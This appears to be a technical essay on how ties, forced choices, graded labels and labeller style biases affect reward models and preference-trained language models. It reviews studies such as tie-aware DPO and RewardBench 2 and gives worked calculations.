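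The readers' votes are a weak standard for testing the AI judge. Any two readers agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers argue that this reflects real differences in taste, because most readers' overall choices closely followed their judgments of at least one specific quality. They also cite three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as evidence that readers still agreed when the difference was clear. But if the readers had voted independently at the observed rates, about two pairs would have been unanimous by chance. The study provides good evidence that the AI judge exaggerated the readers' preferences, but much weaker evidence about which stories were better.

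Benchmark developers sometimes present clear separation between models as a virtue in itself. LMSYS (2024) promoted its AI-judged benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, partly because it separated models more clearly than an earlier benchmark, with tighter confidence intervals. LMSYS also reported 89.1% agreement with Arena's human rankings. The agreement figure is necessary because an AI judge that always favoured longer answers could also separate models clearly, with tight confidence intervals. But agreement over a whole ranking is weak evidence that the judge is right about close pairs.

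### How to find a difference the crowd missed

A direct test would be to show the crowd and a group of specialists the same saved answers. Suppose the crowd splits 500 to 500, while specialists prefer model A in 180 of 300 decisive votes on the same pairs. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, and because the questions and answers would be identical, the difference would have to come from the judges. Neither EuroExec nor Arena's expert ranking can establish that a difference comes from the judges.

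But the specialists might just have different tastes. To show that the crowd missed something, the researchers would need a standard that doesn't depend on either group's preferences, such as a proof with a known error or code that fails a test. They could also point out the error to the crowd and ask for a second vote. If people switch to model A after reading an accurate note, but not after reading an equally confident note about an error that isn't there, then they had overlooked the flaw and it matters to them. For stories there may be no such standard, so a disagreement between readers and critics may stay unresolved.

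Placebo pairs, which compare two answers from the same model, would help detect judges that find gaps where none exist. If specialists or an AI judge find clear winners between two sets of answers from the same model, the larger gaps they find between different models deserve less trust.

The crowd's ties would help explain why its result differs from the specialists'. If voters who call a tie tend to favor the specialists' choice when they have to pick, forcing a choice or handling ties better would recover part of the gap the crowd misses. If they split evenly while the specialists correctly identify the errors, the crowd probably can't see the difference between the answers without help.

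## Reward models trained on forced choices

Arena voters can declare a tie when two answers seem equally good, but the people whose choices train reward models usually have to pick the better one. A pair they would have called a tie is therefore recorded the same way as a clear preference.

### The standard loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives the usual training method from the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the rewards to make this loss small on the labelled pairs:

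loss = −log σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the difference between the two rewards, called the preference strength and written Δr, into the probability of the label. The loss is 0.69 if the rewards are equal, 0.05 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is lower by 3. A Δr of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points and means that 73% of labellers would choose the better answer.

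The formula doesn't allow for ties, yet HH-RLHF, a public set of more than 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, contains pairs that are very hard to separate. In one, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected answer asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave this pair an average preference strength of 0.0027. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite such pairs as a sign that labellers often choose between answers they regard as tied. That explanation is plausible for this pair, but the evidence is indirect because nobody asked the labellers.

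### How coin flips weaken a preference

Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that labellers follow the Rao-Kupper model, in which θ controls how common ties are. They also assume that a labeller who would have called a tie, but has to choose, picks either answer with equal probability. Answer A then receives the label with probability

q = P(A wins) + ½ × P(tie)

This is the expected score under the half-win rule.

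For any one pair, the average loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would reach that point. Setting σ(Δr̂) equal to q and solving gives the theorem:

Δr̂ = Δr* + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δr*)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δr*)) ]

The true preference strength is Δr* and the learned one is Δr̂. If the true strength is zero, the logarithm is zero too. If A is better, the logarithm is negative, and if B is better, it is positive, so the learned strength always lies closer to zero than the true one. It never changes sign. As the true strength grows, the amount lost approaches

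log((1 + θ²) / 2θ)

and never exceeds it.

When the true preference is small, the reward model learns 1 − T₀² times its strength, where T₀ is the share of ties between equally good answers. The half-win rule shrinks small preferences by the same factor. If T₀ is 36% (θ ≈ 2.1), a small preference shrinks by 13%, and no preference shrinks by more than 0.26 in log-odds, or about 45 Elo points.

The upper limit depends on the Rao-Kupper model. In Davidson's model, ties remain fairly common even when one answer is much better, so coin flips do more damage. With the same 36% tie share, the two models give:

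| True preference strength | Learned strength, Rao-Kupper | Learned strength, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 4.74 | 2.98 |

Under Davidson's model, the shrinkage has no limit, because once a true difference is large, each further unit adds only about half a unit to the difference the reward model learns.

The theorem treats each pair separately, which is a slight idealisation. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. The formula gives a learned difference of 0.88 for each of these pairs and 1.80 for A and C. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot match all three, because the two smaller differences add up to 1.76. It would have to compromise, though the mismatch is tiny at this tie share.

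The 36% figure is a larger source of uncertainty because it comes from Arena's voters, and paid labellers with different instructions could have called ties much more or less often.

### Whether tied labellers flip coins

The coin-flip assumption fits poorly with the Rao-Kupper threshold, because a judge who can't declare a tie still has a faint impression of which response is better. If all labellers followed that impression, the labels would fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model would learn every preference at full strength.

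The shrinkage therefore comes entirely from assuming that labellers ignore impressions below the threshold. Jastrow's guesses when judging small weights were right about two times in three, so he did not ignore such impressions.

Real labellers may fall somewhere in between. If a share λ of the tied labels follows the faint impression and coin flips decide the rest, a small preference keeps

1 − (1 − λ) × T₀²

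of its size. With a 36% tie share and λ at one half, the loss falls from 13% to about 6%, and its upper limit from 0.26 to 0.14. If labellers settle ties by a surface feature such as length, the effect is no longer simple shrinkage, because the reward model also learns to favour that feature.

One experiment offers some support for the idea that forced choices between near-equal answers are like coin flips. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used TL;DR, a set of summaries that people had compared in pairs. For each prompt, they picked the pair that an already trained model scored most alike, which gave them about 14,000 pairs. They then trained one model on the original labels and another with the labels on those pairs reversed. The first model's summaries beat human-written ones 58.6% of the time, and the second's did so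 60.9% of the time. With only 256 test summaries, that difference is well within chance, so the labels on these pairs seem to have carried little useful information.

However, the way they chose the pairs makes this result less surprising. The model that picked the pairs had trained on the same labels, so it would have scored a pair further apart if the label fitted the general pattern it had learned. The pairs with the smallest score differences would therefore tend to be those whose labels made the least sense.

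Researchers could test the assumption directly by asking labellers who call a tie to choose anyway. Liu, Ge and Zhu define their datasets by this procedure but did not carry it out with people. A labeller who is paid by the pair and hurries through long answers may well choose more randomly than Jastrow did.

### Why uneven shrinkage matters more

Developers rarely train a language model to maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The best possible model under this objective produces answers A and B with odds of

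(odds in the starting model) × e^(Δr/β)

Only the ratio of Δr to β matters. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and if every preference were 13% too weak, the effect would be the same as setting β 15% too high. Developers usually try several values of β and keep the one that works best, so they would correct uniform shrinkage without knowing it.

Uneven shrinkage is harder to fix. Suppose a factual question and a request for a poem each have a better and a worse answer, with a true preference strength of 0.5. The starting model produces the two answers equally often, and β is 0.1. Training on the true rewards would favour the better answer by 148 to 1 on both prompts. If labellers instead choose at random when they see a tie, and T₀ is 10% for the factual question and 60% for the poem, the odds become 141 to 1 for the factual question and 25 to 1 for the poem. Lowering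 β to 0.065 would restore the poem's odds to 148 to 1 but raise the factual question's odds to about 2,100 to 1.

Shrinkage also varies with the size of the preference, though less. In the Rao-Kupper column above, a strength of 0.2 shrinks by 13% and a strength of 5 shrinks by 5%. One value of β cannot correct both, but the error is modest.

The worse answer to a prompt never gets the higher reward in these cases. The change in scale therefore doesn't affect a developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, or a test that counts how often the reward model scores the right answer higher. A repair that raises accuracy on such a test must do something besides restore the scale.

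### Correcting the loss

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction for datasets that contain no ties. At each training step, their algorithm uses the theorem to estimate the bias in the current preference strength, subtracts that bias, and puts the result into the standard loss.

They tested it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) as an answer's reward, and applies the standard loss to the language model directly. On HH-RLHF, a very small model, Pythia-160M, gave these results:

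| θ | Implied tie share between equals | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 55.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 60.4% |
| 10 | 82% | 59.6% |

All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have had as few as 240 pairs. In that case each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and chance could account for much of the 7-point gain. A larger model, Pythia-2.8B, trained with θ at 5, won 55.8% of decisive verdicts against ordinary DPO when the judge was the language model Llama3-70b, and 53.7% when it was another language model, Qwen2-72b. Both training runs used a β of 0.1, so the correction may have helped by changing the effective strength of the penalty, which tuning β in ordinary DPO could also have done.

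The algorithm as published also appears to correct in the wrong direction. Coin-flip labels reflect a shrunken version of the true preference. To recover the true preference, the loss should shrink the model's own preference strength in the same way before comparing it with the labels. Subtracting the bias stretches it instead, so training produces a preference that has shrunk twice. With θ at 5, a small preference would keep about 31% of its size, compared with 56% if it had shrunk only once. The code may differ from the description, because Liu, Ge and Zhu compare their method to losses that require a wider lead for the chosen answer, which would correct in the right direction.

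Losses of that type subtract a margin, m, from the reward difference:

loss = −log σ(Δr − m)

Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, depending on how much better the labeller had rated the chosen answer. The nonzero margins are much larger than 0.26, the most that coin flips could remove at a 36% tie share. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade the size of the preference in HH-RLHF pairs and used the grades as margins. Accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%. They also found that ordinary reward models' preference strengths clustered near zero, whereas GPT-4's grades were well spread out. Coin-flip labels could cause this clustering, but so could any other disagreement among labellers, and a model that is right only about 60% of the time should not be very confident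 anyway.

### Training on ties

If the data include ties, the loss can use them. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the loss for a clear preference becomes −log σ(Δr − log θ), which subtracts the tie threshold, log θ, from the chosen answer's lead in reward, so a low loss requires a larger lead. For a tie, the loss is the negative log of the tie probability, which pulls the two rewards together.

In a simulation with known rewards, Liu, Ge and Zhu found that this loss measured preference strength more accurately than the standard loss with coin flips. The average error fell by 0.021 when θ was 2 and by 0.035 when it was 10. For a more realistic test, they had to find ties in HH-RLHF, so they asked the same two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Llama called 847 pairs tied (about 0.5% of the dataset) and Qwen 3,553 (about 2%). If people called ties that rarely, coin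 flips would hardly weaken any preference, and the θ of 5 used in training would be far too high.

Because there were so few ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu built smaller training sets in which the share of ties varied. The tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO more often as that share rose, and it did best when the data contained only ties. But this last result is little evidence of what a model can learn from ties. Every preference strength is zero at the start of DPO, which is already the ideal value for a tied pair, so training only on ties with the tie-aware loss leaves the model unchanged. The comparison was in effect between the starting model and one trained on arbitrary preferences.

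Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They built tie-aware versions of DPO from both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson model, and assumed that equally good answers tie half the time. For translation from Chinese, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they used the TL;DR pairs described earlier, and another reward model, PairRM, judged the results against human-written summaries. The table shows each method's best result and the lowest KL divergence at which it occurred. It leaves out one run of ordinary DPO on clear pairs, which scored 67.7 on translation at a KL of 174 but produced output three times as long as the reference:

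| Training method and data | Translation score | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, tied pairs given a winner | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper version, with ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson version, with ties | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

Giving tied pairs a winner made ordinary DPO slightly worse, while the tie-aware versions could use the same pairs without much harm. Their main advantage was getting good results while staying closer to the starting model, most clearly on summaries. At a KL of about 6, the Rao-Kupper version won 65.6% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs won 59.0%. With 256 summaries, one such difference could be luck, but the tie-aware versions also led at other low values of KL. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared methods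 at similar KL, so a change in the scale of rewards alone cannot explain the advantage.

The translation results are less conclusive. Ordinary DPO still scored 67.1 at the highest β the researchers tried on clear pairs, so it might have done equally well at a lower KL with an even higher β. On French, with only about 800 pairs of each type, some Rao-Kupper runs produced long, repetitive translations. One run's output was 57% longer than the reference, and its score on COMET, another quality measure, fell below the starting model's, even though the KL was only 12.

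The same experiments revealed an error that the shrinkage theorem does not cover. On new pairs of nearly equal Chinese translations, DPO trained on clear pairs gave preference strengths that averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. The model had very strong preferences, in both directions, on pairs with no clear winner. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It also weakened preferences on clear pairs, but by a much smaller factor, from an average of 8.2 to 2.9. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which describes a video generation system, likewise reports that the standard loss often gives tied pairs sizeable reward differences, and uses the Rao-Kupper loss with θ at 5 to bring them near zero.

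The theorem describes what a reward model would learn from unlimited labels. In practice, each pair usually has one label, and a large model can memorise that label even when a coin flip decided it. The learned preferences may then be too weak on average but far too strong for many individual pairs.

All the ties in these experiments came from software. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, also trained on ties that people had called, taken from Chatbot Arena. Their method is again a Rao-Kupper version of DPO, with a threshold that implies a 24% tie share between equals. They trained Mistral-7B on Arena data with and without ties, and tested it on pairs with a clear winner:

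| Method | Accuracy, no ties in training | Accuracy, 17% ties in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Adding ties improved the accuracy of TODO, which was designed to use them, and lowered that of ordinary DPO. But TODO with ties scored only one percentage point higher than DPO without them, 78.5% against 77.5%. If the test set had 1,500 pairs, like the one for Guo and colleagues' other dataset, that is a difference of about 15 pairs, which could easily be due to chance. In the other dataset, UltraFeedback, a tie meant that GPT-4 had given both answers the same score. Adding 20% ties there lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%. Human ties have therefore been tested only on a small scale so far, with a promising but uncertain result.

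### Counting a tie as half a label

A simpler approach keeps the standard loss and counts a tie as half a win for each answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They consider the Rao-Kupper model unnecessary because it adds a parameter to tune, and a reward model does not need to predict how often people will call a tie.

Half labels remove the noise of coin flips but not the shrinkage, because both kinds of label have the same average and so lead to the same learned preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues do not regard this as a bias, because they assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, adding a tie option might produce 60% votes for A and 40% ties, which still average 0.8. This holds only if the people who call a tie would otherwise have split evenly. If they lean towards the better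 answer, as Jastrow did, a tie option lowers the average, so half labels understate the preference where forced choices would not.

In their experiments, reducing noise by allowing ties made reward models more accurate. A strong reward model labeled 80,000 pairs. A small Llama model trained on two-way labels reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and one trained on labels that included ties reached 80.2%. For a Gemma model, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.8%. But the researchers generated the labels to fit their assumption, so these results don't show whether it holds for people. In a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, replacing a quarter to three quarters of them with ties raised or lowered RewardBench accuracy by about a point. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

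### Graded labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from ties to grades, where labellers also say how much better one answer is than the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human labels, came with reward models trained on a loss that weighted strong preferences more heavily than slight ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each possible grade of an answer and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

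Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticise weights and margins because developers must set them by hand. Their model learns a threshold for each boundary between grades, such as the one between "slightly better" and "better". If the only grades are better, tied and worse, and the thresholds are symmetric, it reduces to the Rao-Kupper model with a learned θ. This answers part of Liu, Pan and colleagues' objection, since nobody has to tune the thresholds and the method works for any number of grades.

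Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two HelpSteer datasets, which have seven human-assigned grades, and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version of their method had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so the approach looks competitive with older methods but isn't reliably better. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, the symmetric version averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the best older method. With Zephyr-7B and the same data, it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for an older method that turns grades into probabilities.

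They also report that its mistakes were much less severe. On RewardBench, the model trained with the standard loss made 433 errors and scored the wrong answer higher by an average of 3.8, while the one trained with the new method made 282 errors, with an average of 0.5. The drop in errors is a real improvement, but the smaller average may partly reflect a change of scale. The method penalises large thresholds, which can shrink all the rewards along with them. Dividing every reward by ten would also divide the average by ten, without correcting any errors.

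Another of their tests does separate differences in the scale of the rewards from differences in what the models learned. They took reward models trained with the older methods, left the rewards unchanged, and fitted thresholds afterwards to predict the human grades. Such thresholds can undo any stretching or shrinking that depends only on the size of the reward difference. If that were the only problem, these models should have matched the one that learned its thresholds during training. On 448 new pairs, the best of them came within one grade of the human label 49% of the time, compared with 73% for that model.

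## Preference labels on answers the labeller cannot tell apart

According to the shrinkage theorem in the previous section, labellers who choose at random weaken a reward model's preferences but do not reverse them. The worse answer gets the higher reward only if many labellers share a bias toward it. A slight preference for one style of writing can be enough when the difference in quality is too small for people to notice.

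### A style that outweighs a small flaw

Suppose answer B is slightly worse than answer A. If both had the same style, the flaw would lower the log-odds of a labeller choosing B by 0.05, and A would get 51.2% of the labels. But B also has clearer formatting, which raises its log-odds by 0.15. The net effect is

−0.05 + 0.15 = +0.10

and the logistic function turns a log-odds of 0.10 into 52.5% of the labels for B.

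With 100 labels, A would still come out ahead about a quarter of the time. With 100,000, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points, so B's lead over an even split is nearly 16 standard errors. The reward model then learns a preference strength of 0.10 in favour of the worse answer. In practice, a developer would spread that many labels over many pairs, but the result is much the same if the pairs differ in these two ways, because the reward model can learn from all of them that labellers prefer the formatting.

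Training a language model on this reward makes the effect larger. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, the trained model gives B 2.7 times as often as A. With a reward for quality alone, it would have given A 1.6 times as often as B.

Readers can't detect this from the vote count alone, because the labels would split the same way if B really were better by 0.10 and the styles matched. If labellers missed the flaw completely, B's advantage would grow to 0.15. If formatting and quality varied independently in the dataset, the reward model could learn the two effects separately, but it would still add them together because it is trained to predict the labels.

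### Random errors and shared errors

More labels do help against random errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the pairs in four public preference datasets. Reward models trained on the damaged data kept between 79% and 95% of their best test accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, mostly without crossing it.

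This is expected, because swapping 30% of labels at random shrinks every lead to 40% of its original size. An 80% preference becomes 62%, and the same answer stays ahead. A mistaken preference also survives. In the example above, B's share would fall from 52.5% to 51.0%, but with 100,000 labels it would still be six standard errors ahead.

The 79% figure is for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. If that model's best accuracy was 65%, 79% of it is about 51%, hardly better than guessing. With a limited number of labels, noise can therefore hide a weak preference, though it doesn't reverse the preference on average.

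Shared errors are harder to find, because researchers need to know what the right answer would have been. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them by comparing ratings of requests that mean the same thing. The ratings came from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. One researcher judged three of seven pairs of similar requests to be equivalent, so a person with a stable opinion should have rated both versions about the same. The researchers counted a difference of up to 15 points (roughly one standard deviation of the differences within pairs) as consistent, 16 to 30 as marginal and more than 30 as strongly inconsistent.

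Of 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% were consistent, 12.5% were marginal and 16.7% differed by more than 30 points:

| Subject of the two requests | People | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
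| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Large differences were about as common for the app as for the reactor. For the app, they went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving the averages 1.1 points apart. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 14.9 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, because the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points even if every person's two ratings differed by as much as their category allows.

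These pairs only loosely resemble the placebo pairs of taste research. People rated one request at a time instead of choosing between two answers, and the two versions of each request were not identical. The two Goldman Sachs questions are equally harmless, but one is about executives' degrees in general and the other is about the chief executive's college. A rater might also have had a reason to find one reactor request worse. Three pairs are too few to establish how common such shifts are in preference data.

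A second dataset, PRISM, contains true repeats, in which one person rated the same answer from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases do not show how often repeated ratings disagree.

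Inconsistent labellers can also shift the average. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The researchers see this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. The scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who rates most of the dangerous requests near 100 has little room to vary.

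### Labels that reward models cannot predict

Reward models are least accurate on pairs of answers that labellers rate as close. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, grouped test pairs by how much better the labeller had rated the chosen answer. The reward models' accuracy was highest for "significantly better" and fell with each grade down to "negligibly better / unsure". The labels themselves account for part of this drop, because if 55% of labellers would choose one answer, even a perfect reward model can match only 55% of individual labels.

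Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for such pairs without relying on labellers' grades. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged each pair's preference strength across the models. About a quarter of the pairs had an average below zero, which means the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even though they had been trained on the label. Many other pairs had an average close to zero, like the two replies about a running routine described earlier.

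To check whether the labels or the models were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. The researchers also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time.

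Wang and colleagues concluded that most labels in the lowest group were wrong, and reversing those labels did improve accuracy. But this method cannot find an error that labellers share. In the example with answers A and B, all ten reward models would learn to score B higher. A developer who reversed the labels that conflicted with the models' scores would overrule the labellers who chose A, including any who had spotted the flaw. GPT-4 may not be an independent check either, since it could be biased towards the same formatting.

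Strong preferences can also come from superficial features. When the researchers trained only on the tenth of the data with the highest preference strength, the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model picked up surface patterns. Softer labels, which mark the chosen answer as probably rather than certainly better, reduced this problem.

Newer benchmarks test directly for the influence of style. *RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench as setting substance against polish, so a reward model that prefers the more polished answer scores badly. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scores 73.1% on it as a judge, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores 92.8%. These averages mix easy and hard comparisons, and the benchmark's designers knew about the errors they were testing for. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can often pick the better answer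 despite differences in style when somebody can identify that answer, but it doesn't show how well the model detects flaws that nobody has noticed.

### Giving equally good answers similar scores

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested the opposite ability, which is to avoid strong preferences where none are justified. One of the benchmark's six subsets, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for instance, has seven. The score combines two checks:

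- Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one.
- The gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

If "red" scores 4.6, "green" 4.0 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.0, a reward model passes both checks. If "red" scores 7.0, the model passes only the first, because the correct answers are 3.0 apart and the wrong one is 2.0 below "green". Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes neither result, so the test cannot detect uniform shrinkage.

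The leading models in 2025 had very different Ties scores:

| Model | Average over six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

With only 102 prompts, a difference of a few points could be luck, but the gap between 67 and 91 is too large for that. Training data also affects the score. A reward model that Malik and colleagues built on a small Qwen model scored 62.4 on Ties after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after another and 87.6 after both. The best Llama model of similar size gained much less from combining them, rising from 71.1 to 76.4.

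Comparable scores for newer models are scarce because recent studies often skip the Ties subset or change how they score it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both leave it out. *VERA* (2026) includes it but ignores the size of the score gaps, and warns that its results are not comparable with the published ones. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) gives no separate Ties score in its main comparison. Its best overall average was 85.0 under the benchmark's standard conditions, barely above Skywork's 84.1 a year earlier, and 86.0 when the judge also received extra material for each question.

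Some researchers instead treat ties as a fault. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests how well models judge research ideas, found that language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40% of pairs. Its own reward models tied on about 1% of pairs or fewer. But a low tie rate alone does not show that a judge can tell two ideas apart, because scores with many decimal places almost never match exactly, even when a model has no basis for a preference.

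### Ties, grades and restyled copies

Letting labellers call a tie would show how weak a preference is, but it wouldn't correct a shared bias. If labellers follow the Rao-Kupper model and 36% of equal pairs end in a tie, the example would produce 34% of labels for B, 30% for A and 36% ties, so B would still get 53% of the labels that aren't ties. Direct evidence for training on human ties is also limited, since the only test described earlier found a gain of one percentage point over ordinary training without ties.

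Grades carry more information than a bare choice, and some methods infer them from how labellers behave. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method ranks comparisons by response time, separately for each labeller because some people are slower than others, then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward differences. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times.

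The response times in those tests were simulated, but Kaufmann and colleagues report gains on real language data using agreement between labellers as the measure of strength. Neither response time nor agreement separates quality from style, because people may quickly choose a well-formatted answer, and agree on it, without checking its content.

Grades for single answers have a further problem if a dataset spans several years. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became stricter, and they warn that an absolute label from 2023 does not mean the same as one from 2024. If a developer combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years, the 2024 answers will have faced stricter judges, so the reward model could learn to penalize features that are typical of those answers but unrelated to quality. Comparisons between two answers seem less vulnerable, at least over the months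 the study covered.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a newer judge model that learns from both kinds of label. It is trained to give each of two answers a helpfulness score and to rank the two, and it loses reward if its ranking contradicts its scores. This makes its verdicts more coherent, but its scores and ranking can agree and still both be wrong.

Placebo pairs could measure the bias if the labelling batch paired some answers with copies that have the same content but clearer formatting. Pairs of identical answers would miss the style effect because their formatting is the same. In the example, the restyled copy would win 53.7% of the labels, and about 1,900 labels would be enough to detect this. Subtracting the style effect of 0.15 from B's overall advantage of 0.10 gives −0.05, which correctly puts A ahead.

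Measuring the style effect precisely enough for that correction would take many more labels. Even with 100,000 labels on the original pairs, a developer would need about 20,000 on restyled copies for a 90% chance of showing that A is better. The calculation also assumes that formatting adds the same amount whatever the content. No study described here has tried this on reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding repeated and reworded items to labelling batches, but say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency produces better reward models.

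### Checklists and automatic checks

A checklist can help a judge notice a flaw they would miss if they relied on a general impression. The best evidence for this comes from AI judges, not human labellers. *Skill-RM* tested one such judge, the language model Qwen3.5-27B, with several kinds of help. General resources included criteria and instructions for using them. Specific resources added material for each question, such as a reference answer, a list of requirements or the output of an automatic check.

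| Help for the judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| General resources in the prompt | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| General and specific resources in the prompt | 84.6 | 74.9 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| Access to Python | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Structured procedure with general resources | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Structured procedure with general and specific resources | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

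Simply adding general criteria to the prompt made the judge worse. It did better when it followed a procedure that specified which resources applied and required it to record evidence for each criterion before reaching a verdict. Specific resources helped most on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are correct. But when the researchers pasted these resources into the prompt without the procedure, the score on RM-Bench, the test of style bias, fell by 15 points. Human labellers might also use a long checklist badly, though perhaps in different ways.

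A written standard does not guarantee good judgement on other tasks. LMUnit, which scores answers against short tests written in ordinary language, had the best Ties result in 2025. But on a benchmark for ranking answers by how well they follow instructions, the Qwen-based version had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.08, which is close to random order. A checklist also leaves out flaws that its author did not think of.

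When a program can check the answers, its labels are reliable however small the difference looks to a person. *RewardBench 2* includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where only one of four answers complies. A short program can identify that answer every time, but the best of the leading models in 2025 chose correctly in only 66.3% of cases.

But most requests have no such test, and a program that checks one requirement does not assess the rest of the answer. The benchmark's designers therefore also read the answers to make sure that following the instruction had not made them worse in other ways. Access to a tool is not enough either, since the judge in *Skill-RM* did no better on average when it could run Python.

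### When the choice makes no difference to the user

If two answers really are equally good for the user, a wrong label does little direct harm, even if the language model learns to give one more often than the other. Developers could then save money by collecting fewer labels on close pairs and more on clear ones.

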